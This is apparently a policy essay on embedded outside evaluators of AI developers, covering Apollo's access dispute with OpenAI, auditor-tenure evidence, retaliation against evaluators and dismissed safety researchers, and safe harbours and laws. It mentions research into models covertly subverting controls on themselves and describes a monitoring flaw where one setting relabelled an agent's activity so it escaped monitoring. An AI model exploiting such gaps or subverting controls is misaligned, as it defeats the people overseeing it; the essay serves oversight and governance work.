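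Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find records of the gap or ask OpenAI to confirm it. This rule protects readers from rumours and mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of a true and embarrassing statement. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

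OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce's plans partly support this answer. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not finalised the details.

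A separate dispute raises doubts about how freely OpenAI's employees will talk. In October, three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They said in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak and had left employees unsure how they could work with outside organisations. The three denied leaking information to the press and said they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

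The letter gives only their side of why OpenAI dismissed them. They feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI did not end that work, and METR was among the four organisations it chose in November. But even if the dismissals had nothing to do with evaluators, they could still affect conversations, because an employee who isn't sure which conversations are allowed will probably say less.

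Gyges argued in September that METR had too few staff to check Anthropic and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had there. METR's November report counts somewhat against the first complaint, since a small team produced findings that Anthropic's public report had not conveyed. It does not rebut the second, because Anthropic chose to admit METR and could stop doing so.

### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

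Apollo's pilot soon led to an argument about how much OpenAI had agreed to show it. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on November 16, Apollo set out four questions about whether models covertly subvert the controls on themselves or their successors:

- Does training give models an incentive to do this?
- Can tests provoke it?
- Does it happen when OpenAI uses the models internally?
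- Would the models' reasoning reveal it?

OpenAI described the same four questions as claims that Apollo would assess in two stages. For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected models and checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems, and researchers who could explain them.

By December 4, Apollo was complaining publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes. OpenAI's description of the pilot was much broader. Apollo said the narrower scope could leave it unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

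If Meinke is right, Apollo could answer part of the first question and little of the other three for one model. A result such as "we found no incentive for subversion" might be accurate for that part of training without showing how the model behaves elsewhere. Researchers at Nightingale similarly warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

Apollo's complaint and OpenAI's description may differ because OpenAI is referring only to the first stage, while Apollo is judging the access against the whole assignment. This is consistent with OpenAI's November description, in which it promised only "selected" material and described access for the first stage alone. OpenAI may instead have offered less than it had led Apollo to expect. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without seeing the agreement and the requests that OpenAI refused.

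Apollo Research accepted the terms even though, according to EconoTimes, it had already said that they did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. It had also warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" without the necessary access. It may have judged that limited access was better than none, or hoped that a first project would lead to a better one. Moving into the developer's office had not made Apollo's access secure, but Apollo had obtained the right to explain its working conditions publicly, which makes readers less likely to mistake a narrow assessment for a broad one.

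### What else changed along with access

The 2026 assessments found things that ordinary pre-release tests had not. Some of the difference must come from access, because an evaluator cannot find a weakness in software it has never seen. But several other factors changed at the same time.

METR's earlier evaluations mostly tested what a model could do. In March it examined Anthropic's monitoring instead, and in the summer it investigated a past incident. Nobody had tried to do either from outside before, so there are no earlier results to compare with the new ones.

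METR also had more than 11 weeks for its study of Anthropic's research, compared with 10 business days for its test of Claude Mythos 5.1. With ordinary access, a team would probably have learned more in 11 weeks than in two, but it still would not have seen the private risk report.

The models also changed between the two reviews. METR (2026) had reviewed the February version of Anthropic's section on automated research, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. It criticised the company's survey evidence but agreed that the risk was very low. The August version covered newer models. METR again thought the risk was low, but it also thought the models had plausibly passed the early-warning threshold. METR had deeper access for the second review, but its assessment could have changed without that access because the models were more capable. The February review also shows that an evaluator can criticise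 a developer's evidence without working in its offices.

Finally, the companies and the evaluator were unusual. A member of Anthropic's staff started the March collaboration, and METR took part in all four assessments. Developers might have supplied less if they had been reluctant, and a less experienced team might have missed more.

Comparing the public and private versions of the August report avoids most of these problems, because both came from the same company, addressed the same question and covered the same models. The comparison shows that access revealed doubt that Anthropic had left out of its public account. This is only one example, and the difference between the two versions was modest.

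Access can make findings less critical. During its spring review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR softened or dropped some of its criticisms because of private information. If those criticisms were mistaken, the changes made the review more accurate. A good test of access would therefore measure whether findings became more accurate, not just more critical.

Apollo Research makes a stronger claim for access during development. It argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier. Apollo is right about the timing, but METR and Redwood arrived after the incident, so it is unknown whether evaluators already inside OpenAI would have noticed the danger. They might have been studying a different model or reading the wrong logs.

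Evaluators could get better evidence with fairly little effort by recording their conclusions before they see private material. METR tentatively plans to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026. It could first write down its estimates from public information, give them to someone outside the team, and compare them with its conclusions after gaining access. The difference would show what the private information had added. Later incidents might show whether that information had made METR's conclusions more accurate.

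### Whether long stays make evaluators sympathetic

Developers and evaluators are now discussing assessments with no end date. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access because AI systems change quickly and evaluators need to check whether fixes keep working. But evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for years may come to like and trust them, and may then stop checking what the staff tell them.

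In financial auditing, *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) compared US companies by how long their audit firms had served them. Financial reports were of lower quality when the firm had been there for only two or three years than when it had been there for four to eight, and the study found no decline at nine years or more. This suggests that new auditors miss things because they don't yet know the business.

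Long service by one person may be more of a problem than long service by a firm. Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, found that partners in charge of audits in Australia were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail if they had served that client for a long time. But audit quality showed no similar decline when measured by unusual accounting adjustments, another common measure, so the evidence is mixed.

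Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, used a more direct measure, Chinese records of how often auditors corrected companies' draft accounts. Corrections were more common in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the new partner's first year. The departing partner may have been more careful because a successor was about to look at the same accounts, and the successor may have noticed things that their predecessor had come to accept.

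Factory inspections provide similar evidence. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had inspected the factory before or when the supplier paid for the audit. The study was not an experiment, and some factories may have fixed problems between visits, but it still supports changing the individuals who do the work while letting the organisation keep what it has learned.

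The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has resident inspectors who work full-time at nuclear power plants. Federal rules require plant operators to give them immediate access equivalent to regular employees', and forbid operators from warning staff that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC also limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, traditionally to seven years. Inspectors have the employee-like access that AI companies promised in September, but operators cannot withdraw it if they dislike what the inspectors report.

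By that standard, none of the AI assessments has lasted long enough for length alone to be a worry. Bank supervision, which Amodei cited as a precedent, gives a reason for more caution. In 2009, after the financial crisis, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reported that supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York deferred too much to the banks they oversaw. One employee recalled seeing this capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that sympathy can develop quickly, even among officials a bank cannot dismiss.

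Some AI evaluators had close ties to developers before they began working inside them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. People also move between evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before working on alignment evaluations at OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has another reason to avoid offending it. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for the pilots.

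Rotating evaluators too quickly would leave teams inexperienced again. Transluce has only six weeks to learn how OpenAI's internal tests work and judge them, so its team will have little time to become either knowledgeable or complacent. In a continuous assessment, a developer could keep most of the team and regularly bring in a few people with no earlier connection to the company. If the newcomers repeated some of the previous team's checks, differences between the results might show whether familiarity had made the evaluators less critical.

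## How evaluators could be protected from retaliation

Evaluators who work inside a developer depend on it for their equipment, their contacts among the staff and their next assignment. A developer that disliked their findings could retaliate in six main ways:

- It could sue them. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and a judge found that it did so to punish the group for criticism.
- It could ban their accounts, as Midjourney did to the artist Reid Southen.
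- It could cut off their funding or free model use.
- It could narrow the scope of their work, for example by withholding records that it shared last time.
- It could decline to invite them again.
- It could punish employees who speak to them.

Lawsuits and bans leave a record that other people can examine. Other forms of retaliation, such as changing an evaluation's budget or scope or replacing the evaluator, are easier to disguise because developers often have ordinary reasons to make those changes.

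A developer can seriously weaken an evaluation without ending it by narrowing its scope. Charnock and colleagues describe one of the flaws METR found in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026. The software covered only activity that it labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an AI agent's activity, so it was no longer monitored. METR noted that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Evaluators who could read a developer's documents but not test its systems could easily miss a flaw like this.

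### The OpenAI dismissals

The best-documented case of possible retaliation against employees is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, 2026, about a month after METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

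OpenAI first said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 9 it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not disclosed exactly what any of the three did.

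Korbak said OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to the researchers' joint letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

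The only evidence that OpenAI gave contact with METR as the reason is Korbak's account of a private conversation. OpenAI could also have had a legitimate complaint, because an employee can share too much even with an approved outsider. But colleagues who don't know what Korbak did wrong can protect themselves only by telling evaluators less. Wang said the message to staff was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

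Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels evaluators can't see. Evaluators would lose a lot if that happened, because employees "help you find your blind spots", as Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR.

In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to release such policies, called the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies in its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). OpenAI says employees can go to a manager, the human resources, compliance or legal teams, or an anonymous hotline, and that they have the right to report to government agencies.

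An employee who answers questions from an outside evaluator such as METR may not be raising a concern at all, so a whistleblowing policy could easily leave that employee unprotected. Each evaluation agreement could set out in writing what staff may share, and the developer could promise not to discipline anyone who stays within those limits. This would also help the developer, since employees would know what they had to keep secret.

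### Safe harbours for lawsuits and bans

In their 2024 paper on safe harbours, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two voluntary commitments. A *legal* safe harbour is a promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows agreed rules, such as reporting vulnerabilities responsibly. A *technical* safe harbour protects researchers who do this work from having their accounts suspended.

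The technical version is harder to run because a researcher testing a safeguard may send the same requests as a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers for the company. They also suggested a transparent appeals process for researchers who lost their accounts.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with safe harbours at each developer, and a shared system for sending reports to every developer that might have the same problem. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. Sharing reports would also make it harder for one company to suppress a finding, because its competitors would have seen it.

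Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted" safe harbours that depend on the auditor following best practices and do not leave a gap in liability. Such a safe harbour would protect an evaluator who published an embarrassing result, but one who carelessly let someone steal the model should still be liable.

These proposals suit people who test released models through ordinary accounts. They do less for evaluators testing unreleased models, who already have a contract and permission to try things that would get an ordinary user banned. Their accounts stop working when the access window closes, so the developer doesn't need to ban them.

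### Standards and contract terms

On September 18, 2026, six days after Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all signing in a personal capacity. The letter sets five conditions:

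- Evaluators should be independent, keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Developers should use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and be able to speak directly to the developer's board.
- Developers should not retaliate over reasonable methods or unflattering findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

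The condition on retaliation names protections against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding. In principle, it also covers a developer that stops working with a critic, but the letter does not explain how anyone would prevent or prove this.

The condition on independence excludes evaluators that have "other significant commercial business" with the developer. This matters because rewards can influence evaluators as much as threats can. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have a strong reason to avoid upsetting the developer.

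The letter gives the forum's own AEF-1 standard as an example of turning such principles into fixed terms, and names METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. If evaluators record how their working conditions compare with the standard, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI, readers can see where those conditions fell short.

AEF-1 can therefore expose a narrowed scope, but it cannot force a developer to widen it. Evaluators could refuse to work below the standard, but that is hard when the alternative is no access. Apollo Research accepted OpenAI's terms despite having misgivings.

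Brundage and colleagues would make shallow work easier to recognise by giving every audit one of four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
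| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider examination of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If a developer cut an evaluator's access too far for an AAL-2 audit, the report would have to carry the lower label. Customers and governments could see that they were getting less assurance, even if the evaluator was afraid to complain. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their key assumptions stop being true. A developer that dropped a critical evaluator might then have no current report, which would give it a reason to keep the evaluator or find a replacement quickly.

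Contracts can give evaluators stronger protection because they bind the developer. Charnock and colleagues recommend settling access rights, information security, the evaluator's independence and legal protections before an assessment starts. The developer would have to give evaluators any further information they asked for or tell them its specific reason for refusing. It could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, not findings that were merely unfavourable.

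The proposal would also make a senior safety employee formally accountable for the developer's response to evaluators' critical findings. The developer would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and the developer would find it harder to quietly drop an evaluator whose criticism had reached the board.

| Form of retaliation | Proposed protection | What it leaves open |
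|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Legal safe harbour (Longpre and colleagues) | A company could withdraw a voluntary promise |
| Account ban | Technical safe harbour (Longpre and colleagues) | Access to unreleased models |
| Lost funding | Funding that survives unflattering findings (AI Evaluator Forum) | Who would pay |
| Narrowed scope | Agreed access and reasons for refusals (Charnock and colleagues) | The developer still decides |
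| No further invitation | Continuous assessments (Charnock and colleagues) | What happens when the contract ends |
| Punishment of employees | Candid one-to-one talks with staff (AI Evaluator Forum) | Employees' jobs |

### Why a safe harbour is not enough

A safe harbour commits a developer not to sue or ban evaluators, but does not oblige it to help them. The developer could therefore keep that commitment and still never invite its critics back.

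The earlier model of the evaluator's incentive shows why this matters. Let q be the chance that a candid report leads to a lawsuit, and L the cost of fighting it. Candour then pays when

B > pV + qL

where B is the credibility gained from candour, V is the value of future access, and p is the added chance of losing that access. A legal safe harbour removes qL but leaves pV untouched.

For the invented evaluator described earlier, access is worth 4 units a year, or 40 in total after discounting future years at 10%. Being candid brings a gain of 3 units and a 10% chance of losing access. Suppose it also brings a 2% chance of a lawsuit costing 50 units.

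| Protection | Expected cost of a lawsuit | Expected cost of lost access | Total | Does candour pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Safe harbour | 0 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Safe harbour and two years' guaranteed access | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | No |
| Safe harbour and four years' guaranteed access | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Safe harbour, with access outside the developer's control | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

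For this evaluator, a two-year guarantee is too short because most of the value of access comes later. Even a four-year guarantee would weaken as the remaining time shrank. It would keep its full effect only if the developer extended it before seeing each report.

Well-known evaluators may have less reason to worry about lawsuits than this example suggests, while an individual researcher who could not afford a lawyer may have more. A safe harbour could be enough protection for someone who tests public models and has no relationship with the developer to lose.

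### Ways to protect future access

#### Access fixed in advance

The simplest remedy is for a developer to promise, before it sees any results, that evaluators will have access to its next few models. The promise would need to cover the version, depth of access, usage limits and number of working days. Otherwise, a developer could keep it by giving evaluators only two days with an early checkpoint. The 20 business days mentioned in the EU Code and AEF-1 could serve as a default for substantially new models.

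OpenAI's pilots still leave evaluators uncertain about future access. The details of Transluce's follow-up are still open, and OpenAI has only preliminarily agreed to METR's second assessment, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes. Both evaluators could therefore be under pressure while writing up their first findings, because OpenAI would still control whether the next project goes ahead. Signing the second agreement before the first report would remove that pressure with little extra effort.

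#### Stated grounds and an appeal

Developers sometimes need to end access early, so a contract could list the acceptable grounds, such as a security breach, a serious leak, an undisclosed conflict of interest or misuse of the model, and require the developer to give its reasons in writing. Transluce's agreement has a similar limit at the start of the work. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

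The evaluator would also need somewhere to appeal, preferably outside the organisation under assessment. Transluce can take disputes only as far as the OpenAI Foundation's board committee, but it also has the right to publish refusals, which gives OpenAI another reason to act reasonably.

Appeals also have to be quick. METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, so a two-week appeal would have taken up the whole access period. Access could continue during an appeal unless the developer had evidence of an urgent security risk. In that case, the evaluator could get the lost days back if it won.

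These rules would do little about a developer that retaliated by letting the contract expire, because the evaluator would have no termination to appeal. Requiring the developer to explain why it did not renew would help a little, but a reason such as "we wanted a fresh perspective" would be hard to disprove and might be true.

#### Pooled funding

Developers could pay into a common fund that hires evaluators, so that no evaluator depends on a particular client for fees. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that each assessment would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so 20 a year would cost $6 million to $12 million. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

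A fund would help commercial evaluators most. METR already takes no fees, and Transluce accepts no payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and workspace. A fund would make it easier for an evaluator to survive being dropped by a developer, but it could not restore access to unreleased models, which only the developer can supply.

#### Assignment by someone else

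A third party could choose the evaluator, as the researchers did for polluting factories in the Gujarat experiment. A government agency or independent body might keep a list of qualified organisations and pick one at random for each model. The developer could object because of a real conflict of interest but could not ask for a friendlier evaluator.

Having a separate body choose evaluators at random would do the most to remove their fear of not being invited back, since the developer would no longer issue the invitations. It would be hard to set up now because only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced models, and they have different skills. A random choice between METR and SecureBio, for example, would make little sense for a biology evaluation. The body would also need protection, because developers could put pressure on it instead of on the evaluators.

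Constantin reports that OpenAI itself expects several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing an activity's risks. A workable version could divide the job in a similar way, with the third party assigning at least one team for each kind of risk and the developer choosing others. Readers could compare the two sets of reports, and the developer's chosen evaluators would know that another team might expose a finding that was too lenient.

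#### Access required by law

A company can scale back a voluntary promise more easily than it could a legal duty. Mowshowitz points out that when OpenAI announced its November pilots, it presented them as meeting commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's much stronger promise from September.

Charnock and colleagues note that US federal law already gives inspectors access to nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. For AI, a law could give access to government evaluators, private evaluators approved by a regulator, or both. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is a model for private researchers, because a regulator decides who gets a platform's non-public data.

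Access guaranteed by law would also protect evaluators whom developers don't already know and like. But it could bring political pressure, since a government that wants its AI industry to grow may prefer mild findings or appoint evaluators for their loyalty. Using private evaluators alongside a government institute would make it harder for either a developer or a government to control the result.

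### What current law requires

| Rule | Status | Outside evaluation | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; companies choose whether to sign | Independent evaluators test models for systemic risks, with exceptions | Which qualified evaluator to use |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 | Large developers describe how they use third parties | Whether to use any |
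| Illinois's SB 315 | 2026 legislation | Large developers have an independent audit every year | Which auditor to retain |

The EU Code helps developers meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. One provision of the Code, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Signatories do not need outside evaluators if a model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or if they look early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

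The Code's rules on monitoring models after release also include a safe harbour. Signatories agree not to retaliate legally or technically against outside evaluators for their testing or published findings if the evaluators meet conditions such as following the developer's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. A signatory may not sue or ban such an evaluator over a critical paper, but it can still choose someone else for its next pre-release evaluation.

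California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that.

SB 53's whistleblower protections fit the OpenAI dispute poorly. They cover a developer's employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but not an evaluator's staff. They apply to certain reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the authority to act. The law does not list outside evaluators as recipients, so an employee who spoke only to METR would not clearly be protected.

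Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the relevant section. Charnock and colleagues quote this rule in their September 2026 list of regulatory requirements. The section also requires them to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The audit therefore checks whether a company has met its legal duties, and may not include new tests of what its models can do.

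When annual audits are compulsory, a developer can't refuse to be audited. But it still hires the auditor, so it could pick a different one each year unless another rule or a longer contract prevented it. Some listed companies, which must also be audited, have shopped for auditors who would give more favorable opinions. To protect auditors who criticize developers, Illinois could require multi-year contracts and a public explanation when a developer ends one early.

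None of these rules gives a particular evaluator a right to be invited back.

### Developers' objections

#### Security

Developers' most serious objection is that guaranteed access could leave people they no longer trust with access to sensitive information. Evaluators on site may see trade secrets by accident, and one who could read the training code might take valuable ideas to a competitor. OpenAI defended the October dismissals by saying that its work required a high degree of trust.

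Charnock and colleagues recommend vetting and supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site and making them wait before joining a competitor. Developers could also show evaluators a sample of their training environments, since these are mainly sensitive in bulk. Having evaluators study the material in the developer's offices, on the developer's devices, is safer than sending it elsewhere.

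None of these measures requires letting a developer remove an evaluator for a critical finding. A developer could suspend an evaluator immediately after a suspected leak and justify the decision to an independent reviewer later. The developer would have to accept some risk that the reviewer makes the wrong decision, as the public now accepts the risk that a developer will misuse its power to withdraw access.

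Developers also face legal risks. Once they share board minutes or incident reports with an evaluator, a court might be able to demand those documents. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how both sides will handle such demands. This would not remove the risk completely, so some developers will probably share less in writing.

#### Cost

Each evaluation takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff, and live tests can trigger false alarms or disrupt real work. Standard contracts and a staff coordinator for each review would save some of this time. Giving evaluators access to checkpoints takes fairly little work, because developers can use the same kind of interface as for a released model and training can continue during the tests.

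Guaranteeing access for longer would probably save money too, because a team that returns for the next model already knows the developer's systems and needs less help and less set-up time. But no company could offer deep access to every organisation that asked. A rule that guaranteed places for a few qualified teams and gave everyone else safe harbours would cost less than deep access for all, and would still protect the evaluators with the most access to lose.

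#### Unqualified evaluators

A guarantee could also protect bad evaluators, who might give the public false confidence. A developer may have dropped an evaluator because its tests were careless, and it would be unfair to treat every such decision as retaliation.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements. An oversight body could revoke accreditation, and they model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Bad evaluators could still lose their access, but the oversight body would make that decision, and it would have less to gain than the AI developer from silencing a critic.

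Established organisations could write accreditation rules that keep newcomers out, and developers could lobby for standards that favour easy tests. An accreditation system would also take time to build, while developers release new models every few months. Until one exists, a developer could publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and let an outside panel review complaints that it had dropped evaluators because of their findings.
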